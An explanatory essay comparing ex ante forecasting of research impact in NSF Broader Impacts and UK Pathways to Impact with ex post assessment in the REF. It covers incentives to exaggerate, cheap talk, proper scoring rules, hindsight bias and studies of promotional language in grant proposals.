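# Forecasting research impact before funding versus demonstrating it afterwards

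## What each design asks for, who judges it and what follows

To funders, research impact means the benefit that research brings outside the academic world, such as a cheaper drug or a better flood defence. Public funders have tried two ways of considering that benefit when they allocate money. In ex ante assessment, researchers predict a project's benefits before anyone pays for it, and reviewers judge the prediction. In ex post assessment, researchers or their universities describe benefits that have already happened, and judges reward those. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic science and engineering, has judged proposals ex ante since 1997 under its Broader Impacts criterion. The UK research councils, which fund individual projects, did something similar until 2020 through a Pathways to Impact statement. The Research Excellence Framework (REF),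 the UK's periodic assessment of university research, has judged impact ex post since 2014.

### One project, described twice

In an invented example, a chemist, Dr Hale, applies in 2018 for a grant to study how films of bacteria grow inside copper water pipes. She writes that her findings will help water companies keep drinking water clean, that she will hold a workshop for two of them in the final year, and that the project will train two doctoral students. Three reviewers read this along with the science. Neither they nor Dr Hale can know whether her findings will help keep drinking water clean.

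Eight years later, Hale's university writes up the same research as an impact case study. It leaves out the water companies, which came to the workshop and then changed nothing. Instead, it describes how a hospital engineer read one of her papers and began heating the hospital's pipes for ten minutes each night. Eleven other hospitals copied him, and infections from their water systems fell by a third. A letter from the hospitals confirms the figures. Every sentence in the case study is true, but it doesn't mention that the original forecast was wrong, or that four other projects from Hale's department came to nothing in the same years.

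### Broader Impacts

NSF gives its reviewers two criteria. Intellectual Merit is a proposal's potential to advance knowledge, and Broader Impacts is its potential to benefit society. Reviewers work through the same five questions for both. For Broader Impacts they come to this:

- What potential does the work have to benefit society or advance desired social outcomes?
- How far does it explore creative, original or potentially transformative ideas?
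- Is the plan well reasoned and well organised, and does it include a way to assess success?
- How well qualified are the people or the organisation?
- Do they have adequate resources?

Applicants describe the expected benefits in a short statement on the one-page project summary and again in a separate section of the project description. The description is limited to 15 pages, so every paragraph on benefits leaves less room for the science. The benefits may come from the research itself or from activities alongside it, such as teaching or public outreach. Hale's workshop and her doctoral students would both count. An impact statement can therefore combine plans that the applicant can carry out, such as holding a workshop, with forecasts that depend on what other people do, such as cleaner drinking water.

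Outside experts, mostly academics, review the proposals, and an NSF programme officer weighs their advice and recommends which to fund. Under NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), each full proposal now needs at least two reviews, one of which NSF staff may do. No formula fixes how much Broader Impacts should count, and in practice it counts for less than Intellectual Merit. In a survey of NSF staff reported by the National Science Board (2025), which sets NSF's policy, 61% gave more weight to Intellectual Merit, 34% weighed the two equally and 5% leaned towards Broader Impacts. A likely reason is that only 53% of those surveyed found it clear how to assess Broader Impacts, against 96% for Intellectual Merit.

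NSF follows up on funded work to a limited extent. Grantees file a report each year and a final one within 120 days of the grant's end, with a section on impact, and a programme officer approves it. They also write a public summary of outcomes, of 200 to 800 words, which NSF posts unedited with a notice that it has not endorsed the content. Researchers who apply again must describe what earlier grants achieved, as Richards reported in *Merit Review Under Review* when the Board last revised the criteria. All of this is the grantee's own account, and most of it comes too early to show impact. At 120 days after the end of Hale's grant, the hospital engineer might not yet have opened her paper. The reports also do not provide a record of how good the forecasts were. In a presentation, the National Science Board (2026) recommended consistent metrics to "evaluate, track, and report outcomes", which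 suggests that NSF did not have them.

The Broader Impacts criterion still has its old name and questions in late 2026, but changes to the criterion and to the rulebook that contains it have been proposed. A commission of the Board issued its report on 17 December 2025, the first review of the criteria since 2011, as Seger (2026) noted in *Washington Update*. It recommended keeping both criteria, refining their definitions and pursuing a new name for Broader Impacts, "Societal Benefits". NSF also plans to replace the rulebook, guide 24-1. It shelved one successor in 2025 and drafted another, the Guidance on Financial Assistance, which drew more than 3,000 comments. A second round of comments closed on 27 November 2026, according to FASEB's *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology* (2026), a letter from a group of US scientific societies that describes the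 replacement of guide 24-1 as still to come.

NSF has already changed what it counts as a good answer. Since 2010 it has worked from a list of social goals set in law by Congress, including economic competitiveness, public scientific literacy and wider participation in science. UC Davis' *NSF Update*, an advice page for the university's applicants, reports that NSF has since aligned the criterion with the current administration's priorities, and that applicants were asking how they could mention wider participation "and still get funded". The agency's acting head has also promised that applicants responding to discovery research calls will not have to address later-stage development (Stone, 2026, *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*). This may reduce the amount of forecasting applicants have to do, but the criterion still applies.

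### Pathways to Impact

The UK research councils asked applicants for a statement of up to two pages on who might benefit from the research, how they might benefit, and what the team would do to help make that happen. The councils told applicants that they expected a plan for pursuing impact, which could include a budget, rather than a prediction of it. Peer reviewers commented on the statement and funding panels took it into account, but scientific quality came first. A weak statement was more likely to bring a request for revision than to lead to the rejection of a strong proposal, since the councils could delay the start of a grant until the statement was acceptable. Grantees later logged their outputs and outcomes in an online system, Researchfish, but nobody routinely compared the entries with the original statement. On 26 January 2020 the government confirmed that it would cut the impact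 sections from grant applications, and UK Research and Innovation, the councils' umbrella body, dropped them that spring. Research Professional News' *What are the implications of UKRI’s altered impact strategy?* describes a mixture of grief and joy at the news, and a wish for something "less tokenistic" in their place.

### The Research Excellence Framework

The REF takes place every six to eight years. Universities submit their research by subject, in units that roughly match departments, and expert panels grade the submissions. Funding bodies use the results to allocate around £2 billion of public money a year. Impact is one part of the grade, alongside the research outputs and the environment in which the research was done.

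For impact, each unit submits a small number of case studies. The limit for each was four pages in 2014 and five in 2021. The rules for the current exercise, published in December 2025 by the team running it (REF 2029, 2025), set a limit of 2,200 words over three parts. They suggest 100 words to summarise the impact, 600 on the research behind it and 1,500 on the impact itself. The last part covers who benefited, how much, when, and how the research reached them. Units can also list up to six references to the research and up to ten outside sources that could confirm the claims. A source can be a public document, a confidential report, a statement from a beneficiary, or the name of someone an auditor could phone.

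Under the rules, the research must have made a "distinct and material contribution", meaning that without it the impact would not have happened or would have been much smaller. In Hale's case, the university has to persuade the panel that the hospitals would not have started heating their pipes without the research. If the panel disagrees, the case gets no grade. Panels consider only benefits that occurred between 1 August 2020 and 31 July 2028, not benefits expected later. The research can date back to 2008, which allows a gap of up to twenty years between a finding and its use.

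Panels of academics and "research users", people from industry, government or charities, do the judging. They apply two criteria. Reach is the extent and diversity of the beneficiaries, in the gloss that Imperial College London gives its staff, and significance is how much better off those beneficiaries are. Twelve hospitals would be the reach of Hale's research, and the fall in infections its significance. Panels then place each case on a scale of stars:

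| Grade | Impact in terms of reach and significance |
|---|---|
| 4* | Outstanding |
| 3* | Very considerable |
| 2* | Considerable |
| 1* | Recognised but modest |
| Unclassified | Little or none, or the case fails the rules |

Times Higher Education's *The impact of impact* (2015) describes how this went the first time. On the computer science panel, two research users and one academic read each case study. Malcolm Skingle, a drug company executive on the life sciences panel, found the cases easy to assess. He said panellists could ask for corroboration, "but for the most part you didn't" need it. Across all subjects, the average grade was 3.24 out of 4 for impact and 2.90 for research outputs. One would expect high marks when universities choose their own best cases, though lenient marking would also produce them.

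Under the 2029 rules, panels judge a case from its text alone and do not follow the links to its sources. Auditors will check the sources for a proportion of cases, plus any that a panel queries. A university therefore still has more reason to be careful than an NSF applicant making a claim about 2034, because its claims are about the past and a named source, such as a hospital manager, can contradict them.

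Impact counted for 20% of the overall grade in 2014. A fifth of that share went to a separate description of the unit's impact strategy, which left 16% for the case studies. The weight rose to 25% in 2021, and *REF 2029 Town Hall* (Corradi, Emmett and Piotrowski, 2026) confirmed that it will stay there for 2029. Seb Oliver, an astrophysicist at the University of Sussex, calculated that impact had an effective weight of 29% in 2014. Impact grades varied more between departments than output grades did, so they had more effect on the differences in overall grades than the official 20% suggests.

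The final guidance for REF 2029 came out on 11 November 2026, with a submission deadline in November 2028. All four main panels now share one set of criteria and quality definitions, but the quality expected at each star level has not changed, according to REF 2029 (2026). Guidance on audit should follow in spring 2027. The late changes to impact were modest. Roberts (2026), in *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives*, highlights a shorter template for uploading cases and notes that universities no longer need to flag "continuing" cases, which report further benefits from research submitted in an earlier exercise. An older change may matter more. Until 2021 the underpinning research had to reach a 2* standard, but the December 2025 rules removed that threshold.

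### Single projects and selected successes

NSF and the research councils judged projects one application at a time, and every application had to address impact, even if the project had little prospect of any. The REF judges a handful of successes that a university has picked from everything its staff did over many years, so it does not check whether grant applicants' predictions came true.

Each unit submits only a few case studies relative to its size. In 2014 a unit needed roughly one for every ten academics. Under the December 2025 rules for REF 2029, a unit with the equivalent of 100 full-time staff submits six, and a unit with 170 submits eight. Universities are told to choose their strongest examples, which are not expected to represent the unit's research as a whole. A unit gets an unclassified grade for each missing case study and may not submit extra ones. Universities have also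 adjusted their staff counts to limit how many case studies they need. In 2014, according to Times Higher Education, a suspicious number of submissions had staff counts just below the threshold for one more case study.

So a panel that reads six excellent case studies learns that the department had at least six successes, but not how many projects failed or what share of the department's spending went to the six. An NSF panel sees all its proposals, good and bad, but before anyone knows which are which.

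The money also goes to different recipients. A successful NSF applicant gets a grant for the project in the application. A successful REF case earns money for the university, as part of a block grant that is not tied to the research in the case study. Hale may receive none of it. If she has moved to another university by 2028, only the university where she did the work can use the claim. About £1.6 billion a year depended in part on the 2014 results, and universities submitted nearly 7,000 case studies. A fifth of that budget, divided evenly among the cases, comes to about £46,000 per case per year until the next exercise. This is a rough upper limit on the average, because part of the budget did not depend on the grades. Amounts also varied widely, since England's funding formula paid four times as much for 4* work as for 3* and nothing for anything lower.

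### Three things that "honest" can mean

When people ask which of the two designs gives more honest information, "honest" can refer to at least three properties, and a design can achieve one without the others. Sincerity is whether the person making a claim believes it. Accuracy is whether the claim matches what happened. Discrimination, which forecasters call resolution, is whether claims separate the projects that will have impact from those that will not.

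Suppose Hale believed her sentence about water companies, as she had believed the same thing about every project she ever proposed. Then the sentence was sincere, but it was inaccurate, because the companies changed nothing. It also did not discriminate between strong and weak projects, because she would have written it just as readily about a project with no prospects.

A claim about impact can also be accurate by luck, even if the applicant doesn't believe it. Suppose a researcher with no faith in his own work copies a line about helping hospitals from someone else's successful application into all five of his proposals, and one of the five projects does help hospitals. A funder who read all five proposals could not have told which claim would turn out to be accurate.

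Forecasts can discriminate between stronger and weaker projects even when they are insincere and too high. Suppose a funder asks ten applicants for the probability that their project will change practice somewhere. Two privately think 40% and the other eight think 5%, but all ten double their figure before they write it down. If the private guesses were any good, the funder can still find the two best projects by picking the two highest figures. Exaggeration harms the choice between projects only when some applicants exaggerate more than others.

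A funder choosing among proposals on a fixed budget therefore needs discrimination most, while a government that wants to tell taxpayers what they got for their money needs accuracy. The REF is designed for the government's purpose. Its case studies describe events that an auditor can check, and its panels can tell a large benefit from a small one. But the four pipe projects that came to nothing never reach the panel, so even perfectly accurate case studies cannot show how those projects differed from Hale's in 2018.

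## When an applicant has reason to tell the truth

Dr Hale needed only one sentence in 2018 to say that her findings would help keep drinking water clean. How much a funder should learn from that sentence depends less on her sincerity than on how many people with weak projects would have written the same thing.

### What an unchecked claim is worth

Suppose a funder receives 100 applications, and 10 of the projects would have a large impact, but the funder can't tell which. If all 100 applicants claim a large impact, the claims don't help the funder identify those 10, so the chance that any given project is one of them is still 10%.

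Now suppose that some applicants hold back, so that 90% of the strong projects and 60% of the weak ones come with the claim. That makes 9 claims from strong projects and 54 from weak ones, and the chance rises to 9 in 63, or about 14%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

P(strong | claim) = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 0.14

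Finally, suppose the funder starts checking claims, and only 10% of applicants with weak projects still make them. There are now 9 claims from strong projects and 9 from weak ones, so a project with a claim has a 50% chance of being strong. Applicants with strong projects write the same claims as before, but those claims are more informative because most applicants with weak projects have stopped making them.

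NSF and the UK research councils required every applicant to address impact, which came close to having everyone claim it. Reviewers could still learn something from how specific or well planned a statement was, but only if such a statement was harder to write for a weak project.

### When exaggeration pays

Let G be what an applicant gains by exaggerating, d the chance that someone detects it, and L what detection would cost her. Compared with telling the truth, exaggerating is worth G − dL on average. She therefore does better to tell the truth when

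d × L > G

This leaves out conscience. Many researchers dislike lying even when nobody will find out, and that dislike belongs on the left-hand side as a further deterrent. But a funder can't set its strength, which varies from person to person, so relying on it favours the least scrupulous applicants.

On a grant form, the left-hand side is tiny. Suppose a bolder claim raises Hale's chance of a £400,000 grant by five percentage points, which is worth £20,000 if she values the grant at its full amount. If the chance that anyone will ever check the claim against what happened is one in a hundred, the penalty would have to exceed £2 million to deter her. The real penalty is close to zero, since NSF's reports come too early to show most impact and the UK councils made no routine comparison.

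Even a funder who compared forecasts with results would have trouble proving exaggeration. If an applicant honestly and accurately gives her project a 30% chance of success, it still has a 70% chance of failing, so one failure is poor evidence of dishonesty. Promises are easier to check, because a programme officer can find out whether Hale held her workshop.

With a REF case study, a lie is far more likely to be detected, because the events are over and an auditor can phone the hospital. But there is also more to gain from lying, because 4* work earns four times as much funding as 3* work. Suppose an honest account of Hale's twelve hospitals would earn 3* and bring her university £100,000 before the next exercise, while a false account of forty hospitals would earn 4* and bring £400,000. If an auditor discovers the lie and has the case marked unclassified, the university gets nothing. That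 threat alone would keep the university honest only if the chance of detection were above 75%.

Auditors will check only some cases, so losing a grade is probably too weak a deterrent by itself. At a 10% chance of detection, the full cost of being caught would have to exceed £3 million. A misconduct inquiry, public embarrassment and suspicion of the university's other submissions might add up to that. They would do more to deter a university from inventing a hospital than from exaggerating the research's role, since no auditor can observe what the hospitals would have done without Hale's paper.

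### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a sender with private information and a receiver who hears her message, then takes an action that affects them both. They found that when the two want different things, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that she can convey more when their interests are closer.

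For example, suppose a project's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The funder wants to award a grant that matches the quality, and the applicant always wants one that is 10 points larger. If the funder believed exact figures, every applicant would add 10. But applicants can still credibly report whether their project is below or above 30. The funder responds with the middle of the reported range, which is 15 or 65. An applicant whose project is exactly at 30 would like a grant of 40, which is midway between the two, so either report suits her equally. Anyone below 30 prefers the lower grant and anyone above 30 prefers the higher one, so they all report truthfully. If applicants want 25 points more than the funder does, their reports carry no information.

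Real applicants' interests are usually further from the funder's than that. Hale wants the grant whether her project is strong or weak, so any phrase that improved her odds would soon appear in everyone's applications. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can reveal everything when their interests are identical to the receiver's, but when their interests are directly opposed, only "babbling" remains, meaning messages that carry no information. Applicants and funders share some interests, since few researchers want to spend three years on a project they expect to fail. That may keep the worst ideas from being submitted, but it gives applicants little reason to admit that a project is merely decent.

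*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. An impact statement is close to the cheap-talk end, and an audited case study is nearer to disclosure.

### Paying for accurate forecasts

Weather forecasters faced a related problem. Brier (1950) complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that forecasters whose employer graded them by a poor method could do better by "playing the system" than by reporting what they thought. He proposed that they state probabilities and be scored on the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average of these squared gaps over many forecasts, and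 lower is better.

Suppose Hale believes that her project has a chance p of changing practice somewhere, and she reports r. Her expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p
= (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

Her report doesn't affect the last term. The squared term is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so she minimises her expected score by reporting what she believes. If she believes the probability is 20%, she expects a score of 0.16 if she reports 20% and 0.32 if she reports 60%.

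*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting her true belief, and strictly proper if any other report gives her a worse expected score. Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. If the funder used the plain gap instead of its square, the best report would be 0% for Hale and for anyone else who believed the chance was below one half.

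The Brier score also rewards discrimination. Brier gave an example of ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19 on his original scale, which runs from 0 to 2 because he added the gaps for rain and for no rain. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have had the overall frequency exactly right. She would still have scored much worse, at 0.42, because she couldn't tell the wet days from the dry ones. Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, also base their model of how researchers choose projects on strictly proper rules.

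### When the forecast decides who gets the money

The proof assumes that Hale cares only about her score, but a grant applicant cares much more about the grant. Suppose the funder fines her £10,000 times her Brier score. Saying 60% when she believes 20% then costs her an extra £1,600 on average. If the grant is worth £100,000 to her, exaggerating is worthwhile once it raises her chance of funding by two percentage points. The funder could increase the fine, but a fine large enough to deter exaggeration would also deter honest applicants with risky projects, because an honest forecast of 50% has the worst expected score.

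Another difficulty arises even for an expert with nothing at stake in the decision. Funders see results only from the projects they fund. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) illustrate this in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* with a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only one third. The company will pay her for improving the forecast, but only for the option it chooses, because it will never see how the other would have done.

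If she tells the truth, the company chooses wind and she earns zero, because she had nothing to add to the wind forecast. If she says that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she earns an expected 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast. Nobody tests her claim about wind, and the company makes the worse investment.

Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. Traders bet on what would happen under each option, the decision-maker picks the option with the best forecast, and the organiser cancels the bets on the others. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that traders lose nothing on cancelled bets, so distorting the market for a rejected option can cost them nothing. A grant reviewer can similarly talk down a promising proposal, and if the funder then rejects it, no result will show that she was wrong.

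There are ways around this, though all are awkward for a funder. Chen and colleagues proved that strict honesty requires every option to have some chance of being chosen, including the ones that look bad. A funder would therefore have to pick some projects by lottery. A poor project's chance can be small, but if it wins, the funder has to increase the payment for its forecast in proportion, multiplying it by 100 for a 1% chance. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) note in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* that this leads to highly variable rewards and large worst-case losses.

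*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes compensation rules for experts who want a particular decision, a problem that a lottery does not solve. For example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain, then decides whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so he would like her to expect rain. The mayor adjusts his pay to offset his interest in the hall, so that his pay and private benefit add up to a proper score. For grants, this would mean paying rejected applicants, or charging successful ones, until applicants no longer care which group they are in. The funder would also have to know what the grant is worth to each applicant. Without that knowledge, Boutilier could only put bounds on how far people would misreport. Another difficulty is that a funder cannot score a forecast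 about a project that was never funded, while the mayor can check the weather whichever venue she chooses.

Another approach is to ask an expert for a recommendation and give him a share in the result. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows that to get an honest recommendation of the best option, the payment has to work like shares in the principal's project, given or sold to the expert. If he were paid by Brier score instead, he would recommend a project that is certain to fail over one with an even chance of success, because the certain failure scores a perfect zero while the other has an expected score of 0.25 at best. Shares avoid this because he profits only if the project does well. But for an applicant, the shares would have to outweigh the salary and standing that come with any grant, whether the project is good or bad.

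Wang and Pfeiffer's solution is to score forecasts against something the funder can observe for every proposal. For example, reviewers might predict an independent expert's opinion of each one. The funder could then score forecasts about rejected projects too, and do it within weeks. In their simulations, software agents trained this way performed about as well as a calculation that used all their information at once. But the substitute measure has to be related to real impact, and the people who supply it must not collude with the forecasters. If the independent expert favors fashionable topics, the scoring will reward reviewers for predicting that preference.

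Competition between forecasters may also help. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) rewards forecasters for beating each other, so that one's gain is another's loss. Steering the funder towards an easily predicted project then brings no advantage, because rivals can predict it just as easily. Forecasts about projects that the funder doesn't choose can still be inaccurate. The scheme can prevent these errors only if the funder favours projects on which the forecasters disagree, but then a little noise in the forecasts can lead to a poor choice. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) still describes the problem as a known boundary, and lists random selection, compensation and substitute outcomes as ways around it.

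Even so, an applicant is not a good source of probabilities about her own project. It is more practical to ask people who neither receive the grant nor depend on those who do, as some funders have tried by scoring their own staff's forecasts. Forecasts about rejected projects would still go unscored, but these forecasters would have much less reason to distort them.

### True claims and misleading conclusions

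Ex post assessment avoids most of these problems, because the benefit has either happened or not. But the author still chooses what to report. In theory, if Hale could easily prove a success but doesn't report one, a sceptical reader should assume there was none. The REF's quota removes this inference, because a department that submits its six permitted case studies has an innocent reason not to report anything else.

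Six true successes can also come from luck. Suppose a department has run 120 projects, each with the same 5% chance of a large impact. On average, six will succeed and fill the quota. The case studies would show the panel real benefits, but the department could not have picked the winners beforehand, and studying them would not help a funder choose which projects to back.

Readers who know the outcome may find clues anyway. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read only the account. Others also read a last sentence saying how the war had ended, and different groups got different endings, most of them false. All the students then estimated how likely each of four endings had been, given the account. Those who had read no ending gave a British victory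 a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%.

Learning of an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 such comparisons across four stories, by 10.8 percentage points on average. It also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after some defeats. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and the gap shrank only slightly, to 9.2 points.

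Later evidence suggests a smaller and less dependable effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small effect overall, a correlation of 0.17. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online replication catalogue, lists one success from 2021 and two failures from 2024 and 2025. The successful replication had 890 participants and found a fairly large bias of 0.6 standard deviations. It seems reasonable to expect some hindsight bias in people who read case studies, but not necessarily a shift of 23 points.

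Outcome bias is a separate error that can occur even when everyone agrees on the odds. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described a surgeon's decision to operate on a man with heart disease, with an 8% risk that the operation would kill him. Twenty students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the man recovered and −0.05 when he died, although the surgeon had known the same things in both versions. The difference averaged 0.70 points across all the matched cases. This result has held up better. Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people online, and FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* lists it as a successful replication.

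REF panels grade the size of a benefit rather than the funder's judgement, so the two biases need not distort their grades much. They matter more when a funder reads Hale's case study and decides that the hospitals' interest was foreseeable, or that whoever approved her grant has unusually good judgement. But Baron and Hershey accepted that outcomes are legitimate evidence of what a decision-maker knew when evaluators can't see it for themselves, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive them. Grant applicants have such a motive, which is a good reason to look at their results.

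Results are easier to interpret alongside a forecast written down beforehand, and memory is a poor substitute for one. Fischhoff also describes a study of people who estimated the chances of various events just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Asked later to recall their estimates, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. Hale may come to remember that she always had hospitals in mind, but she mentioned only water companies in her 2018 application.

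## What applicants wrote when asked to predict impact

Applicants risk little by exaggerating, but that doesn't mean most of them do. Researchers have studied what applicants did by asking them or by analysing what they wrote.

### What academics admitted

Jennifer Chubb, a doctoral student at the University of York, interviewed 51 academics about research impact, most of them between 2011 and 2013. Thirty worked at a university in the UK and 21 at one in Australia. Both countries required grant applicants to describe the benefits they expected. In *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact*, Chubb and Watermeyer (2017) reported what 50 academics said about their impact statements.

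For her thesis, *Instrumentalism and epistemic responsibility*, Chubb (2017) chose her UK interviewees from a list of more than 500 applications that the university had sent to the research councils since 2009, the year Pathways to Impact began. Most of the people she approached agreed to take part. They were mid-career or senior researchers who had written grant applications, in fields as different as music and soil science. Kidd, Chubb and Forstenzer (2021), who reused the interviews in *Epistemic corruption and the research impact agenda*, say the invitation described a study of the challenges of the impact agenda. The questions concerned academic freedom, the value of knowledge, and researchers' responsibilities as seekers of truth. Interviewees brought up dishonesty in their answers, although Chubb had not set out to measure it.

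Many interviewees said that they or their colleagues embellished their predictions of impact. A UK chemistry professor said, "if I want to do basic science, I have to tell you lies". An Australian law professor claimed that any academic who had never bluffed, lied or embellished to get a grant would be in trouble with the head of department. Most blamed the competition for money, and a few said they were protecting a field that might otherwise lose its funding. Some had also read impact statements as reviewers. One of them, a UK languages lecturer, divided the statements into those that ignored the question and those she didn't believe.

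Some interviewees felt that their integrity depended on their research, and that the impact statement was separate. This may explain how people who would never falsify a result could exaggerate without much guilt. They also tended to regard "bullshit" as less serious than lying. Chubb points out that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought it was worse, because a liar keeps track of the truth while a bullshitter doesn't care about it. That indifference is a problem for a funder, because such statements don't help it choose between projects.

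Applied researchers were much less troubled. An Australian engineer told Chubb that research without impact was not really research, and others said that their industrial funders had always expected results they could use. The pressure to exaggerate seems to have been greatest for people in theoretical subjects, who had the least to report. If so, the exaggeration was uneven, which made it harder for funders to compare applicants. For example, if an engineer honestly claims a 40% chance of changing practice, and a pure mathematician who privately thinks 5% also writes 40%, the funder can't tell that the engineer's work is more likely to have an impact.

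The interviews are good evidence that some applicants exaggerated and that some senior academics thought this normal, but they can't show how common exaggeration was. Chubb reports what "many" or "several" people said but gives no counts, and some of them were describing what they thought colleagues did. She identifies speakers by subject, country, rank and sex. Several of the most striking admissions carry the same label, a male chemistry professor in the UK, so one or two outspoken people may have supplied much of the material. She also didn't compare what people told her with the statements they had submitted. Inviting people to discuss the challenges of a new and unpopular policy may also have encouraged complaints. Chubb herself says some of the interviewees' accounts of exaggerating may have been "hyperbolic and embellished".

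*Impact sensationalism*, by Chubb and Watermeyer, quotes a more favourable account from Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council. He said that a small number of proposals went too far but most were accurate, and that expert reviewers could recognise the fictitious ones. Reviewers do catch some exaggeration. One of Chubb's biologists, for example, received feedback that his impact statement was a bit exaggerated. But reviewers can judge only whether a forecast is plausible, not whether it is accurate.

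### Counting promotional words

Funders keep most proposals confidential, so people who study the text often have only the abstracts of successful ones. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, analysed 901,717 abstracts of projects funded between 1985 and 2020 by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. They looked for adjectives whose frequency had changed, and classed one as hype if writers could often have deleted it or used a neutral word without changing the information in the sentence. Of the 139 adjectives they classed as hype, including "novel", "critical" and "transformative", 130 had become more common. The share of abstracts containing at least one hype adjective rose from 72% in 1985 to 97% in 2020.

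The method may overstate the trend a little. Millar and colleagues judged the words by how applicants used them in 2020, so they could have missed some that were popular in 1985 but have since gone out of fashion. Still, one would expect an increase when applicants can make claims without having to back them up, since they copy whatever seems to work for others.

Applicants may also have been copying the funder. In a companion paper on NIH's own calls for proposals, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022) found 138 of the 139 words in 16,495 announcements, and the words' overall frequency rose by 41% between 1992 and 2020. An applicant who promises something "scalable" may just be repeating what the call asked for. But the paper compares yearly trends, and two trends can rise in similar ways without any copying. Researchers also used more of these words when they had results to report. In *Promotional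 Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023) found that 133 of the words had become more common across 2.4 million abstracts of papers from NIH-funded research.

Successful applications alone can't show whether promotional words helped applicants get funding. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) also included rejected applications. The study counted the same 139 words in the full text of 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, and of 2,649 applications to NIH and 561 to NSF from one US university. In a typical proposal, about one word in 100 was promotional. At the Danish foundation, each extra percentage point was associated with 46% higher odds of funding, after adjusting for factors such as the applicant's publications and past grants. The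 estimated chance of success was 11% for the least promotional proposals and 21% for the most promotional.

Few proposals are at those extremes, so the effect is smaller than it sounds. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, give the raw averages for more than 11,000 biomedical applications to NIH and the same foundation. Promotional words made up 1.02% of the text in successful applications to the foundation and 0.98% in unsuccessful ones. In a proposal of about average length, 2,800 words, that is a difference of one word. Proposals varied by much more than this, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. On a rough calculation, a randomly chosen successful application would be more promotional than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one only 53% of the time.

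The promotional language did carry some information about the research. Peng and colleagues scored the novelty of the Danish proposals by whether their reference lists combined earlier work in unusual ways. More promotional proposals tended to score higher, which suggests that applicants with new ideas are somewhat more likely to promote them. Among projects that won funding, more promotional proposals also led to papers in more highly cited journals. A proposal with 2% promotional words had a predicted average journal impact factor (roughly, the number of citations a journal's recent papers receive) of 8.6, compared with 6.9 for a proposal with 1%.

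But promotional words are a weak signal of novelty. Proposals with one standard deviation more of them scored about half a point higher on novelty, on a scale where half of all proposals were more than six points from the median. This measure of novelty also had no detectable relationship with funding. If reviewers were using promotional words to find novel projects, novel projects should win funding more often, unless reviewers were marking them down for some other reason. Alternatively, confident or well-coached applicants may use more of these words and also do better in review.

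The studies are also limited as evidence on impact statements because they cover whole abstracts or proposals, so they count a "novel" laboratory method the same as a "transformative" benefit to patients. And a journal's citation rate is a poor measure of the benefits outside academia that Hale was asked to predict.

Peng and colleagues also replaced the promotional words with neutral synonyms. A language model trained to detect positive sentiment then gave most of the proposals a lower score. This is expected, since the changes included swapping "revolutionary" for "different". No human reviewers took part, so the experiment doesn't show that the words affect funding decisions.

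In Qiu and colleagues' Danish data, the youngest applicants used nearly 50% more promotional language than the oldest, and applicants for the largest grants used more than applicants for the smallest. A reviewer who wanted to discount this language would therefore have to adjust by different amounts for different applicants.

### When fluent prose costs almost nothing

Even a claim that nobody checks can be informative if it takes effort to write. Suppose that a detailed, well-informed plan for working with water companies would improve an applicant's chances by an amount worth five days of her time. Hale already knows the companies' engineers and can write the plan in two days, so she does. A rival who has never met a water engineer would need ten days to write anything as convincing, so he settles for a vague paragraph. The reviewer can now tell them apart. Economists call this costly signalling,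 and it works as long as

cost to a strong applicant < benefit of the signal < cost to a weak applicant

If a language model lets both applicants write a convincing plan in an hour, both will do it, and the reviewer can no longer tell which one knows the engineers.

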